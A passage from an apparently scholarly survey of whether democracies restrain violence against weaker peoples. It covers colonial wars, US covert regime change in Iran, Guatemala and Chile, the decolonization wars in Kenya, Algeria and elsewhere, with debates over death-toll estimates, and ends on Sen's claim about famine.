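Several of these states changed regime over the period, so the table does not compare democracies directly with autocracies. But Britain and the United States, which had elected governments throughout, differ by 35 points. Britain fought many short wars against organized armies, such as that of the Sikhs in the 1840s, whose courage British officers admired. Two-thirds of the American cases were wars against Native Americans, which settlers often helped to start and fight. After controlling for such conditions,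 MacDonald found no significant difference between Britain and the other powers.

Stronger colonial powers were somewhat less likely to target civilians, which would fit Downes's argument about desperation. But the evidence is weak, and the effect almost disappears when MacDonald compares each power only with itself. Even colonial powers that were far stronger than their opponents usually attacked civilians.

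These figures cover only wars that took place, so they cannot show whether democracies started fewer wars or let more colonies go peacefully, as Goldsmith and He found they did in the twentieth century.

### The Boers and the Zulus

Two British wars in southern Africa, a few years apart, show why race is hard to separate from other causes. In the South African War of 1899–1902, Britain fought the Boers, white farmers of mostly Dutch descent who had two republics. When the Boers turned to guerrilla warfare in 1900, the British army burned farms and moved women and children into what it called concentration camps. About 28,000 Boers died there, most of them children. The army also held Black Africans in separate camps, where at least 14,000 died.

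In 1906, some Zulu chiefdoms in the British colony of Natal refused to pay a new poll tax, and the government sent militia against them. One historian whom MacDonald cites estimates that the militia destroyed 753 homesteads in the second phase of the fighting alone. In a single district in the last phase, the militia burned more than 7,000 huts and left 30,000 people homeless. When starving women and children came out of the forest to look for food and shelter, the militia drove them back. About 3,000 to 4,000 Africans and 24 whites died.

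Both wars count as civilian victimization in MacDonald's data, but MacDonald argues that officials recognized limits in the war against the Boers and not in Natal. The army set up the Boer camps partly to keep homeless families from starving, and officials tried to improve conditions after critics in Britain protested. The cabinet banned expanding bullets, and the army charged three officers with murdering Boer prisoners and civilians. In Natal the militia used expanding bullets and, according to MacDonald, nobody objected. The militia also killed nearly every African man it came across in two of the main "battles".

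This contrast supports the idea that race affected what officials thought they could do. Still, being white did not keep Boers safe from the British army. Far more Boer civilians died in the camps than Zulus did in the rebellion, though the South African War was longer and much larger. The two wars were also under different control. The army in the South African War answered to a cabinet in London, which had to face Parliament, while most of the fighting in 1906 was done by the militia of Natal, a colony whose white settlers elected their own government. Either race or local control by settlers could explain why nobody stopped the Natal militia.

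Strachan adds that the treatment of the Boers was not entirely new. When the British invaded Zululand in 1879, they destroyed its farms and sacked its capital, and women and children suffered too. An army used to fighting this way in Africa could do much the same to white farmers once they became guerrillas.

### Settlers with votes

Settlers in democracies could often vote, while the people whose land they wanted usually could not. MacDonald lists 12 American wars against Native American peoples between 1832 and 1886, and American forces targeted civilians in every one. In the Black Hawk War of 1832, fought in Illinois and what is now Wisconsin, settlers killed women and children. During the Apache War of the 1860s, some settlers volunteered to hunt Apaches for payment by the scalp.

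Something similar happened in the Australian colony of Queensland, which had an elected parliament when white farmers fought the Kalkadoon, an Aboriginal people, in the 1870s and 1880s. To clear land for grazing, armed groups poisoned crops and kidnapped women and children. Settlers and the colony's Native Police carried out what MacDonald calls a campaign of near-extermination.

Settlers without a vote could also bring violence. Japan, for example, had many settlers in Korea and targeted civilians when it put down a rebellion there between 1907 and 1910. But an elected government that tried to restrain its settlers risked losing their votes, and it had no votes to gain from the people they were driving off the land.

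## United States covert regime change in the Cold War

A powerful state can change who governs a weaker people without going to war. It can pay for a coup, arm rebels, plot to kill a leader or fund one side in an election, and then deny it. Counts of wars leave out most of these operations, but scholars know a good deal about US operations during the Cold War from congressional investigations and declassified files.

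### Seventy attempts

*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) uses archives to list 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. An attempt counts as overt if the United States openly used military force, and as covert if it tried to hide its part in an assassination plot, a coup, an election or a dissident movement. Local people started some of these plots, with Americans in a secondary role. The list also includes secret funding for pro-American parties in France, Italy and Japan, meant to keep the left out of power.

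O'Rourke sorts the attempts by the kind of security Washington sought. Offensive operations aimed to overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance. Preventive operations aimed to stop a country from becoming a threat later, for instance by joining the Soviet bloc. Hegemonic operations aimed to keep a weaker country in the Western Hemisphere subordinate.

| Motive | Covert attempts | Successes | Success rate |
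|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| Preventive | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| Hegemonic | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| All | 64 | 25 | 39% |

Success here means only that the side Washington backed took or kept power. The table leaves out two operations, in Syria and Grenada, that Washington aborted before they began. The book apparently includes them in its figures for the three motives, which would explain why those figures add up to 66.

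Four of the six overt attempts (67 percent) replaced the government. One different outcome would have moved that rate by 17 points, so it is weak evidence on whether open force works better than covert action.

The covert success rate also depends on how O'Rourke counted attempts. In 1949 and 1950 the United States began helping dissidents in 15 communist territories, including several Soviet republics, and she counts each as a separate attempt. All 15 failed. Without them, the rate rises from 39 to 51 percent.

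Success rates also varied by tactic. Only 4 of 35 attempts to support dissident groups succeeded, compared with 9 of 13 coups. The parties that Washington secretly helped won about three-quarters of 16 elections, although O'Rourke notes that many were already ahead in the polls.

### Elected governments as targets

In 44 of the 64 covert attempts, the United States backed authoritarian forces. In eight, it tried to make an authoritarian state more democratic. O'Rourke argues that American officials supported democracy where they thought most people shared their interests, and a junta or a dictator where they thought only a minority did.

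She counts at least six operations that tried to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. Her list includes six well-documented cases in which the government that fell had taken office through an election or the vote of an elected parliament: Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954, Congo in 1960, British Guiana in the early 1960s, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. These may not be the same six, since in British Guiana the opposition took power through an election.

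O'Rourke found in statistical tests that covert regime change was most likely to succeed against weak states, democracies and American allies. Democracies were probably more vulnerable because an elected government usually leaves opposition parties and newspapers free to operate, so a foreign power can find people to pay. Electing a government may therefore have made it easier for Washington to remove the government of a weak state. These operations don't contradict the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely go to war with each other, because none of them counts as a war between democracies.

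### Iran, 1953

In 1951 Iran's parliament nationalized the oil industry, which a British company had run, and backed Mohammad Mossadegh as prime minister. Britain wanted American help to remove him. Harry Truman's administration declined, but Dwight Eisenhower's agreed in 1953, partly because it feared that Iran's communists would gain from the crisis.

A secret CIA history from 1954, which *The New York Times* published in 2000, describes the operation. In April 1953 the agency's director approved $1 million to bring Mossadegh down by any means. American and British officers bribed journalists and members of parliament, recruited army officers, and pressed a reluctant shah to sign a decree dismissing the prime minister. Iranian agents posing as communists threatened Muslim clerics.

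The first attempt, on the night of 15 August, failed. Soldiers loyal to Mossadegh arrested the officer who brought the decree, the shah fled, and CIA headquarters told its team in Tehran to stop. Four days later, crowds marched against Mossadegh and army units joined them. By evening General Fazlollah Zahedi, whom the plotters had chosen, was in power.

Some historians think Iranians decided the outcome, because the CIA had nearly given up. Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, mainly credits senior clerics who feared communism and wanted the shah back. Mossadegh had also lost allies by dissolving parliament after a referendum without a secret ballot. The political scientist Mark Gasiorowski gives the CIA more weight, because its agents helped stir up the crowds and had already recruited some of the officers. Bayandor may be right about 19 August, but the shah would probably not have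 signed the decree that set off the crisis without foreign pressure.

A court sentenced Mossadegh to three years in prison, and after that he lived under house arrest until he died in 1967. The shah ruled with few limits until the revolution of 1979. His secret police, which the CIA helped set up in 1957, tortured opponents. In 1954 American companies received a 40 percent share in the consortium that took over running Iran's oil.

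### Guatemala, 1954

Guatemalans elected Jacobo Arbenz president in 1950. His land reform took uncultivated land from large estates, including those of the American-owned United Fruit Company, and gave plots to about 100,000 families. He also took advice from leaders of the country's small communist party.

According to declassified CIA records, Eisenhower's administration approved an operation against Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, in August 1953, with a budget of about $3 million. The CIA trained and armed a few hundred exiles under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas. It also ran a radio station that it passed off as broadcasting from inside Guatemala, and used it to announce invented victories. CIA officers drew up lists of Guatemalans to kill, although an agency historian who reviewed the files in 1995 found no evidence that anyone had carried out these killings.

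The exiles crossed the border in June 1954 and soon stalled. Guatemala's army was strong enough to beat them, but its commanders refused to fight, and Arbenz resigned.

Historians disagree about why the officers refused. Frederick Marks argued in 1990 that Guatemalan opposition to Arbenz mattered more than the CIA. Jim Handy traces the officers' hostility to the land reform, which encouraged peasants to organize and weakened the army's control of the countryside. Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed many of the people involved, concluded that the officers feared an American invasion if they defeated the exiles. If he is right, Guatemalans decided the outcome, but under an American threat.

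Castillo Armas reversed the land reform and took the vote away from people who could not read, who were most of the adult population. One of his guards shot him in 1957. A civil war lasted from 1960 to 1996. A UN-backed truth commission estimated in 1999 that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared. It held the state's forces and allied paramilitaries responsible for 93 percent of the violations it documented, and concluded that the army had committed acts of genocide against Maya communities between 1981 and 1983.

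It is hard to say how many of these deaths resulted from the 1954 operation. The coup closed off a peaceful route to land reform, and the United States later trained and equipped the Guatemalan army. But the worst massacres came 27 years after the coup, and El Salvador and Nicaragua also went through dictatorship and civil war without a CIA coup in the 1950s. Those two countries are imperfect comparisons, since Washington also supported their armies for long periods.

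### Chile, 1970 to 1973

In 1964 the CIA spent more than $2.6 million to help Eduardo Frei, a Christian Democrat, defeat the socialist Salvador Allende in Chile's presidential election. Allende came first in the 1970 election, but without a majority, so the Chilean congress had to confirm him. On 15 September Richard Nixon ordered the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to keep Allende from taking office. Helms's handwritten notes of the meeting include the phrase "make the economy scream". Nixon did not want the American embassy involved.

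The CIA looked for Chilean officers who would stage a coup. The army's commander, General René Schneider, stood in the way because he insisted that soldiers should respect the constitution. The CIA gave submachine guns to one group that planned to kidnap him. Another group, which had also been in contact with the CIA, tried to seize him first and shot him. He died three days later, after congress had confirmed Allende.

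Over the next three years the CIA spent several million dollars on opposition parties and the newspaper *El Mercurio*, and Washington cut aid and discouraged loans to Chile. The armed forces seized power on 11 September 1973. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the CIA in 1975, found no evidence that Americans took part directly in the coup. A few days after the coup, Henry Kissinger told Nixon by phone that the United States had not done it but had helped to create the conditions.

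Weyland (2018), in *Limits of US Influence*, argues that the United States had less effect on the coups in Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 than many accounts claim. Booth (2025), in *Further and better limits of expectation*, criticizes this argument and later work that plays down American influence on Latin America's waves of dictatorship.

The contrast between 1970 and 1973 supports Weyland's explanation. In 1970 the CIA pushed hard for a coup in Chile but failed because the army's commander opposed it. By 1973 Chile had inflation of several hundred percent, long strikes and a hostile congress, and officers staged a coup largely on their own initiative. But American money had helped the opposition survive and American pressure had worsened the economy, so the domestic and American explanations overlap.

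General Augusto Pinochet ruled until 1990. Official Chilean commissions concluded that his regime killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people, and recognized about 38,000 survivors of political imprisonment and torture. O'Rourke also counts as a success a later covert operation in Chile, from 1984 to 1989, when Washington was helping opponents of the dictator it had once welcomed.

### Measuring what followed

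Estimating the harm requires estimating what would have happened without the operation, and the studies do this in different ways.

O'Rourke compares the targets with states where the United States did not attempt regime change. She uses probit models, which estimate the chance of a yes-or-no event, such as a civil war, while holding other conditions constant. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) summarize the results in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of reviews of her book with her reply. Targeted states were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing in the following years, especially if the attempt failed. Failed attempts also made later military disputes with the United States more likely, and successful ones did not make them less likely.

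Washington did not choose its targets at random, however. O'Rourke argues that it intervened only where it could find a plausible replacement for the government. A country with a strong and determined opposition may already be close to civil war, and statistical controls can't fully remove that difference between targets and other countries. More than half of the covert attempts supported dissidents, many of them fighting their governments, so some of the civil conflict was part of the intervention rather than a later consequence.

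About half of the governments that took power through these operations later fell to assassination, war, revolution or a coup. O'Rourke argues that a new leader faces the same domestic and regional pressures as the old one. If he resists these pressures to please Washington, he looks like a puppet and needs more aid to survive. If he gives in, Washington has gained little.

*The Consequences of CIA-Sponsored Regime Change in Latin America* (Absher, Grier and Grier, 2024) studies five cases: Ecuador in 1963; Brazil, Bolivia and Chile in 1964; and Panama in 1981. It estimates how each country would have done without the intervention and compares the estimate with what happened. Economists often make such estimates with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries. They choose weights that make the average closely match the affected country before the event, then use the average's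 later path as the estimate.

Five years after the interventions, income per person was on average 10 percent lower than predicted. Measures of free expression, civil liberties and the rule of law were 20 to 35 percent lower. Average democracy scores were almost 200 percent lower, which is possible only because Polity scores can be negative. A score 200 percent lower than predicted could be −4 instead of +4, or −1 instead of +1, so we cannot tell from the percentage alone how much democracy these countries lost.

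With only five cases, the average depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Two of them, Ecuador in 1963 and Panama in 1981, are not on O'Rourke's list. In Panama, the ruler, Omar Torrijos, died in a plane crash that no one has proved the CIA caused. The Chilean case is the 1964 election, and Chile went on electing its governments until 1973. The average leaves out the overthrow of Arbenz and of Allende. For Chile after 1973, a synthetic control gives a worse result, with income per person far below that of the comparison countries for at least 15 years.

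Absher and colleagues also looked at 25 other coups in the region between 1963 and 1981. The countries where the CIA intervened had been richer, with an average income of $4,109 per person the year before the coup, compared with $3,196 in the others. They had also been more democratic, with more civil liberties. The CIA was therefore not targeting governments that were already failing by regional standards. Because this comparison covers only conditions before the coups, it does not show that CIA-sponsored coups did more damage than others. If local officers would have seized power anyway, as Weyland's argument suggests for Brazil, the harm due to Washington should be measured against a coup without the CIA, and is smaller than 10 percent of income.

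The United States does not seem to have gained much either. Researchers report in Good Authority, a political science website, that imposing a new government reduces trade between the two countries because the intervention causes instability. Some companies did profit. When officials secretly approved operations against governments that had seized American companies' property, those companies' share prices rose, although the public knew nothing about the decision.

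### Why a democracy hid its operations

O'Rourke argues that officials favored secrecy mainly because it reduced the potential harm to the United States. If an operation failed, the target was less likely to retaliate and other countries were less likely to blame Washington. Secrecy also let officials break principles they defended in public. In return, they accepted a higher risk of failure, because an operation small enough to hide was often too small to work. In more than 70 percent of cases, someone publicly accused the United States of meddling at the time, so secrecy often meant only that officials denied involvement.

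Hiding operations from voters was one of several reasons for secrecy, and it is hard to separate from the others. Autocracies hide their operations too. Stalin concealed Soviet pilots in the Korean War by ordering them to speak Chinese over the radio, according to *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble 2019), a review of O'Rourke's book and of *Secret Wars* by the political scientist Austin Carson. Carson argues that rival governments often knew about each other's covert operations and kept quiet to stop a conflict from growing. In his view, democratic leaders hid them partly to keep hawkish voters from demanding a bigger war.

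Preble doubts that voters were so eager for war. When George W. Bush's administration revealed in 2007 that Iran was helping insurgents in Iraq, Americans did not call for an attack on Iran. He thinks leaders wanted secrecy so they could avoid Congress and public debate, and points to a State Department memo from the Korean War that advised keeping the freedom to take limited action against Soviet forces without a declaration of war. On either view, leaders used secrecy to make the decision without the voters.

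Fear of exposure limited what presidents attempted. In 1961 John F. Kennedy cancelled an air strike during the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, partly to hide the American role, and the invasion failed. But he also feared a Soviet response in Berlin, so this isn't clear evidence that voters restrained him. Limiting operations to avoid exposure also didn't always help the people in the target country. It encouraged small operations that were likely to fail, and the states that survived such attempts had the greatest risk of later violence.

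Other evidence suggests that leaders avoided accountability to voters. Nixon hid the 1970 plan for a coup in Chile even from his ambassador there. In 1954 the CIA's director persuaded the publisher of *The New York Times* to keep a reporter out of Guatemala. Electing new presidents did not end covert regime change. According to O'Rourke, every Cold War president except Gerald Ford authorized at least one attempt to change a government in the Western Hemisphere.

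Rovner and colleagues ask why officials kept using a method that failed so often. O'Rourke replies that a country as rich as the United States could afford the failures, and that the foreigners it supported, rather than American troops, bore most of the losses and risks. Voters had little reason to punish failures that affected them so little, even when they heard about them. Congress tightened its oversight after the Church Committee made some operations public in 1975, but the United States still began 16 new covert attempts at regime change in the last decade of the Cold War.

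## British and French violence in the wars of decolonization

Between 1945 and 1962 Britain and France fought several wars against people who wanted to leave their empires. By then nearly all adult citizens in both countries could vote, so their governments were more democratic than the ones that had conquered these colonies. Britain declared "emergencies" in Malaya and Kenya rather than wars, and French officials spoke of "maintaining order" in Algeria. Historians have reconstructed what soldiers and police did from official files, court cases, censuses and survivor interviews, but officials had deliberately removed some of the evidence.

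### The files Britain removed

In 1961 the Colonial Office, the ministry that ran most British colonies, told officials which papers to keep from the governments that would replace them. According to *Colonial Fragility*, a 2022 study of these files, the papers to be withheld included any that might embarrass the British government, the police or the army, reveal intelligence sources, or be used "unethically" by new ministers. Officials burned many papers, dumped some at sea and sent others to Britain. In late 1963 the governor's office in Nairobi packed eight crates of secret papers for London, including the defence committee's files on the recent rebellion.

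In 2009 five Kenyans sued the British government over their treatment in detention. The case forced the Foreign Office to admit in 2011 that it was holding thousands of colonial files at Hanslope Park, a government site in Buckinghamshire. The Foreign Office has since released almost 20,000 files from about 40 former colonies, as History Workshop's *Memory Exiled* reports. It blamed neglect, but *Colonial Fragility* uses the department's own papers to argue that officials hid the files deliberately. In an interview for VICE's *Here's What the British Government Has Been Hiding from You*, the archivist Mandy Banton described a 1980s list that recorded 11 boxes of Kenyan files as destroyed. She thinks officials destroyed them in London around 1980, long after Kenya's independence.

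Officials removed embarrassing files, so the surviving files probably understate the abuse. These files can also mislead. MacDonald notes that colonial officials described massacres as "battles" and recorded prisoners whom soldiers had executed as "shot while trying to escape". The rebels' side is even harder to recover. The captured Mau Mau papers used in *Who Deserves to Die*, a study of the Kenyan rebels' killings, survive only in English translations that circulated among intelligence officials.

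According to History News Network, most historians find that the Hanslope Park files add detail to the known history of the empire without overturning it. The files mattered more in court, where they supported the claimants' accounts of torture.

### Kenya, 1952 to 1960

Mau Mau was a secret movement, mostly of Kikuyu farmers and labourers, that wanted the land white settlers had taken in Kenya's highlands. Its members swore oaths of loyalty and killed Africans who opposed them. The governor declared an emergency in October 1952. The government relied heavily on African "loyalists" from the same communities as the rebels (Branch 2007, *The Enemy Within*). The rebels killed about 1,800 African civilians, 200 soldiers and police, and 32 white settlers, according to figures in Africa Review of Books' *Imperial Reckoning, The Untold Story of Britain's Gulag in Kenya*.

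The government detained tens of thousands of people without trial. By official figures, the camps held over 70,000 detainees and convicts at their peak in 1954. Estimates of how many people passed through them in total range from about 100,000 to 320,000. According to a review in Times Higher Education, the government detained perhaps a quarter of all Kikuyu men.

Camp staff tried to make detainees confess and renounce their oaths. Those who cooperated moved towards release through a chain of camps that officials called the Pipeline. From 1957, officers at the Mwea camps beat those who still refused, to break their resistance. Kenya's attorney general, Eric Griffith-Jones, helped draft rules that permitted some of this force. In June 1957 he warned the governor in a letter, "If therefore we are going to sin, we must sin quietly." The letter was later found at Hanslope Park.

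Outside the camps, the government moved more than a million people into about 800 guarded villages from 1954, to cut the rebels off from food and help. Curfews kept families from their fields, and hunger and disease spread, though defenders of the policy say the villages protected people from Mau Mau. The government hanged 1,090 people convicted by special courts, most of them for crimes other than murder, such as possessing ammunition. France executed about 200 people during the much larger war in Algeria.

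### How many Kenyans died

The official count was about 11,500 Mau Mau rebels killed by the end of 1956. The historian David Anderson puts the number of Mau Mau dead at more than 20,000. The historian Caroline Elkins argued in *Imperial Reckoning* (2005) that between 130,000 and 300,000 Kikuyu were "unaccounted for".

Elkins compared the censuses of 1948 and 1962. Between them, the population of the Kikuyu and two related peoples, the Embu and Meru, grew by 42.4 percent, while that of three groups further from the fighting grew by 61.4 percent. Applying the gap of about 19 points to the 1.555 million Kikuyu, Embu and Meru counted in 1948 gives a shortfall of nearly 300,000 people.

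David Elstein, a British broadcaster and a hostile critic of the book, objected in a 2005 letter to The New York Review of Books that the three peoples had grown at very different rates. The Kikuyu grew by 56 percent and the Meru by 35 percent, while the Embu shrank by 15 percent, though nobody had suggested that the Embu suffered far more than the Kikuyu. The demographer John Blacker, who had planned the 1962 census for the colonial government, pointed out that the census had changed its ethnic categories. Applying Elkins's method to the Kikuyu alone reduces the gap to about 56,000 people.

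Even with consistent categories, a census gap includes children who were never born because their fathers were in detention. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. In *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, Gaddy and Gargiulo (2025) used data from countries with good records to test how well a population's growth over ten years predicts its growth over the next five. The typical error was 0.32 percentage points a year. Over the 14 years between Kenya's censuses, that error would change Elkins's total by more than 100,000. They conclude that estimates of this kind are too sensitive to be informative.

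Blacker (2007), in *The demography of Mau Mau*, used a different method. He estimated child deaths from the 1948 and 1969 censuses, in which women had reported how many children they had borne and how many were still alive, and used a model to infer deaths at other ages. He estimated 30,000 to 60,000 excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the emergency, and suggested 50,000 as a round figure. About 26,000 of those were children under ten. He acknowledged that the data were fragile and the margins of error large.

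Blacker's estimate rules out Elkins's highest figures, but it is still about four times the official count of rebels killed. It also suggests that most of the dead were not fighters. His total includes about 15,000 violent deaths already known, so hunger and disease, made worse by the forced move into villages, probably killed most of the others.

Critics also questioned Elkins's reliance on interviews with survivors. Bernard Porter, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, replied that many accounts supported each other and matched the written evidence, and that some white settlers openly described the torture to her. Her account of torture has held up much better than her estimate of the death toll.

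### Hola and the 2013 settlement

On 3 March 1959 guards at Hola camp beat 11 detainees to death while forcing a group of 85 to work. Officials first announced that the men had died after drinking water from a cart, but a coroner found that the beatings had killed them. The House of Commons debated the deaths in June and again on 27 July, when Enoch Powell, a Conservative, attacked his own party's government. He argued that Britain could not apply a lower standard of responsibility in Africa than at home.

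The debate did the government little harm with voters, and the Conservatives won a larger majority in October. No minister lost his post over Hola, and prosecutors charged nobody. But the new colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, later said that Hola had convinced him the old methods of rule could not continue. The emergency ended in January 1960, and Kenya became independent in December 1963.

In June 2013 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, announced a settlement with 5,228 Kenyans. In his *Statement to Parliament on settlement of Mau Mau claims*, he acknowledged that the colonial administration had tortured Kenyans and said the government "sincerely regrets" it. The settlement totaled £19.9 million including legal costs, an average of less than £3,810 per claimant. Hague still denied that British taxpayers were liable and said the agreement set no precedent. In 2018 the High Court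 dismissed a claim by about 40,000 other Kenyans, largely because too much time had passed for a fair trial.

### Algeria, 1954 to 1962

French law treated Algeria as part of France. About a million European settlers lived there among some nine million Muslims. A 1947 law gave the two groups the same number of seats in an Algerian assembly, and officials then rigged the elections for the Muslim seats. In November 1954 the National Liberation Front (FLN) began a war for independence. It killed civilians too, including many of the roughly 120 people who died in its attacks around Philippeville in August 1955. By the official count, French soldiers and settlers killed more than 1,200 Muslims in response. The FLN put the number at 12,000.

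The French government knew about torture in Algeria by March 1955, when Roger Wuillaume, a senior inspector, reported that police regularly used water and electricity on prisoners and recommended legalizing some of these methods. The governor general refused, but the torture continued. A year later the National Assembly voted 455 to 76 to give the government special powers in Algeria, without knowing exactly how it would use them.

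In January 1957 the authorities gave General Jacques Massu's paratroopers police powers in the city of Algiers, where FLN bombs were killing civilians. Massu's men broke the bombing network within months. They tortured prisoners with electric shocks and near-drowning and secretly killed some of them. Paul Teitgen, the official in charge of the city's police, had been tortured by the Gestapo. He resigned that September and later said that 3,024 detainees had disappeared. Historians dispute his figure but agree that soldiers killed many prisoners. In a 2001 book that drew on army files, the historian Raphaëlle Branche concluded that torture had become a routine part of intelligence work across Algeria.

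The army also moved more than two million people, about a quarter of the Muslim population, into guarded settlements. In 1959 Michel Rocard, a young official who later became prime minister, reported that about one child died every two days in a settlement of 1,000 people. At that rate, nearly a fifth of the settlement's people would die in a year. Rocard visited only some of the settlements, so the national death toll cannot be calculated from his figure.

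French citizens could read about all this, though the government tried to limit what they learned. Henri Alleg, a communist newspaper editor, described his own torture in *La Question* (1958), which sold more than 60,000 copies before the authorities seized it. The authorities also confiscated many issues of critical newspapers, but they did not silence the press completely, and Rocard's report leaked within months.

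Estimates of Algerian deaths differ as widely as those for Kenya. The Algerian state puts the number at 1.5 million, while the French army counted about 141,000 enemy fighters killed. The historians Xavier Yacono and Charles-Robert Ageron compared censuses and estimated roughly 250,000 to 300,000 deaths. Gaddy and Gargiulo consider this method unreliable, but it can still help test the figure of 1.5 million. Algeria had about 8.5 million Muslims in 1954 and about 12 million people in 1966. For the war to have killed 1.5 million, the population would have had to be growing by nearly 4 percent a year without those deaths, faster than in almost any country on record. A toll of 250,000 would be about 3 percent of Algeria's Muslims, close to the share that Blacker's estimate implies for the Kikuyu, Embu and Meru.

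French governments were slow to admit responsibility. Amnesties passed from 1962 onwards protected soldiers from prosecution, and parliament did not officially call the conflict in Algeria a war until 1999. In 2000 General Jacques Massu expressed regret over the torture, and General Paul Aussaresses, who had run a secret unit in Algiers, soon described killing prisoners himself. The amnesties prevented his trial for the killings, but a court later fined him for justifying war crimes in his memoirs. President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged in 2018 that soldiers had tortured the mathematician Maurice Audin and had killed him or let him die. In 2021 he condemned the killing of Algerian protesters in Paris on 17 October 1961, when police shot, beat or drowned dozens of people, perhaps more than 200.

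### Sétif, Madagascar and Malaya

French forces had killed thousands of Algerians before the Algerian War began. On 8 May 1945 police fired on nationalists at a victory parade in Sétif, and Algerians then killed about 100 Europeans in the region. The army, navy and settler militias attacked villages for weeks. Officials reported just over 1,000 Muslim deaths, Algerian nationalists claimed 45,000, and many historians now estimate several thousand to 20,000. France then had a provisional government and no elected parliament.

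In March 1947, nationalists in Madagascar attacked French garrisons and settlers. The colony elected deputies to the parliament in Paris, but parliament lifted their immunity and a court sentenced two of them to death. The two were later reprieved. French officials first estimated that about 89,000 Malagasy had died, then lowered the figure to about 11,000. The historian Jean Fremigacci estimates 30,000 to 40,000. He thinks about 10,000 of them died from violence and the rest from hunger and disease after villagers fled into the forest.

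In Malaya, Britain fought communist guerrillas, most of them ethnic Chinese, from 1948 to 1960. It moved about 500,000 people, mainly poor Chinese farmers, into guarded "New Villages". In December 1948 Scots Guards shot 24 unarmed villagers at Batang Kali, and British courts later refused to order a public inquiry. Recorded deaths in the war included about 6,700 guerrillas and at least 2,500 civilians. Guerrillas killed most of the civilians. Researchers have no estimate of deaths in the New Villages comparable to Blacker's for Kenya. Britain promised Malaya independence during the war and granted it in 1957, which weakened the communists' main appeal.

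### The Dutch and the Portuguese

The Netherlands was also a democracy when it tried to retake Indonesia, whose leaders had declared independence in 1945. Dutch forces launched two large offensives, which the government called "police actions". In South Sulawesi, Captain Raymond Westerling's special forces executed at least 3,000 people, many of them in front of their neighbours. The historian Christiaan Harinck and colleagues counted nearly 100,000 Indonesian deaths in Dutch military reports.

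In 1969, after a veteran described war crimes on television, the Dutch government reviewed its files and acknowledged "excesses" but said that the army as a whole had behaved correctly. It held that position for about half a century. In 2022 a large state-funded research programme concluded that Dutch forces' use of extreme violence had been frequent and structural, and that politicians, commanders and judges had tolerated it. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, apologized the same day.

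The clearest comparison with an autocracy is Portugal, whose dictatorship fought independence movements in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique from 1961. Its army burned villages and resettled people much as the British and French had, and its secret police tortured suspects. In December 1972 Portuguese commandos killed several hundred villagers at Wiriyamu in Mozambique. Censors kept the massacre out of the Portuguese press, but *The Times* of London published a missionary's account in July 1973. Portugal's prime minister apologized in 2022, almost half a century after the country became a democracy.

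| War | Government at home | People moved into guarded settlements | Deaths in the colonial power's forces | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaya, 1948–60 | Democracy | About 500,000 | About 1,900 | Guerrillas defeated, independence in 1957 |
| Kenya, 1952–60 | Democracy | Over 1 million | About 200 | Rebels defeated by 1956, independence in 1963 |
| Algeria, 1954–62 | Democracy | Over 2 million | About 25,000 | Negotiated independence |
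| Indonesia, 1945–49 | Democracy | No comparable programme | About 5,000 | Independence under foreign pressure |
| Angola, Guinea and Mozambique, 1961–74 | Dictatorship | About 2 million | Over 8,000 | Coup in Lisbon, then independence |

The forces in the table include police and troops recruited in the colonies. Portugal's methods look much like those of the democracies, but its wars lasted longer, and the government that started them never agreed to leave. It is unclear whether Portugal also killed more people, because nobody has a reliable count of African civilian deaths. Dictatorship may not be the only reason its wars lasted longer, since Portugal was poorer than Britain or France and its rulers thought it needed the colonies to matter in the world.

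### Do democracies lose because their citizens object?

The political scientist Gil Merom argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that a strong state usually needs brutality to defeat a determined guerrilla movement with acceptable losses. In a democracy, he says, an educated minority will find the brutality intolerable and turn opinion against the war. Restraining the army also turns citizens against the war, because more of their own soldiers die. Merom expects this conflict between government and public to be sharpest when the army depends on conscripts, because the government then relies on society for soldiers as well as votes. His cases are France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam.

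Algeria fits much of this. By 1960 the French army had badly weakened the FLN inside the country, but France left two years later. Well over a million conscripts had served there, and writers, clergy and students had campaigned against torture. In Indochina, where France fought without conscripts, the war lasted nearly eight years and ended only after a military defeat. But it is hard to show that brutality, rather than cost, changed French minds. President Charles de Gaulle said in 1961 that Algeria cost France more than it brought in, and about three-quarters of French voters backed self-determination for Algeria in a referendum that year.

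The other wars fit Merom's theory less well. Britain won in Malaya and Kenya with harsh methods, although young conscripts served in both wars. Most Dutch parties supported the war in Indonesia, and the Netherlands gave way largely because the United States threatened to withhold aid. Portugal, which had no free press or competitive elections, lost when its officers turned against the war. Merom does not claim that only democracies lose, but defeats like Portugal's make it harder to blame democracy for the others. The political scientist Jason Lyall compared 286 insurgencies since 1800 and found no evidence that democracies lost more often or fought longer than similar autocracies.

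The process Merom describes would give weak peoples some protection if citizens objected to brutality as such. Many British citizens did not object to the brutality in Kenya, even though they could have known about it. A historian writing for OUPblog argues that colonial violence in these years was more open than secret, and that a wide range of people and institutions in Britain knew of it. Opposition may have been stronger over Algeria because citizens themselves suffered more from that war. About 25,000 soldiers died on the French side in Algeria, while the forces fighting Mau Mau lost about 200 soldiers and police, many of them African.

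## Famine deaths in colonies ruled by democracies

Hunger and disease probably killed more people than violence did in the Kenyan emergency. Famines in British India killed far more. Even on low estimates, more than ten million people died in them between 1876 and 1943, while India's government answered to an elected parliament in London.

### Sen's claim

The economist Amartya Sen, who saw the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child, argues that democracy prevents famines. Sen (1998) wrote in *Insurance Against Famine* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a country with a democratic government and a fairly free press.

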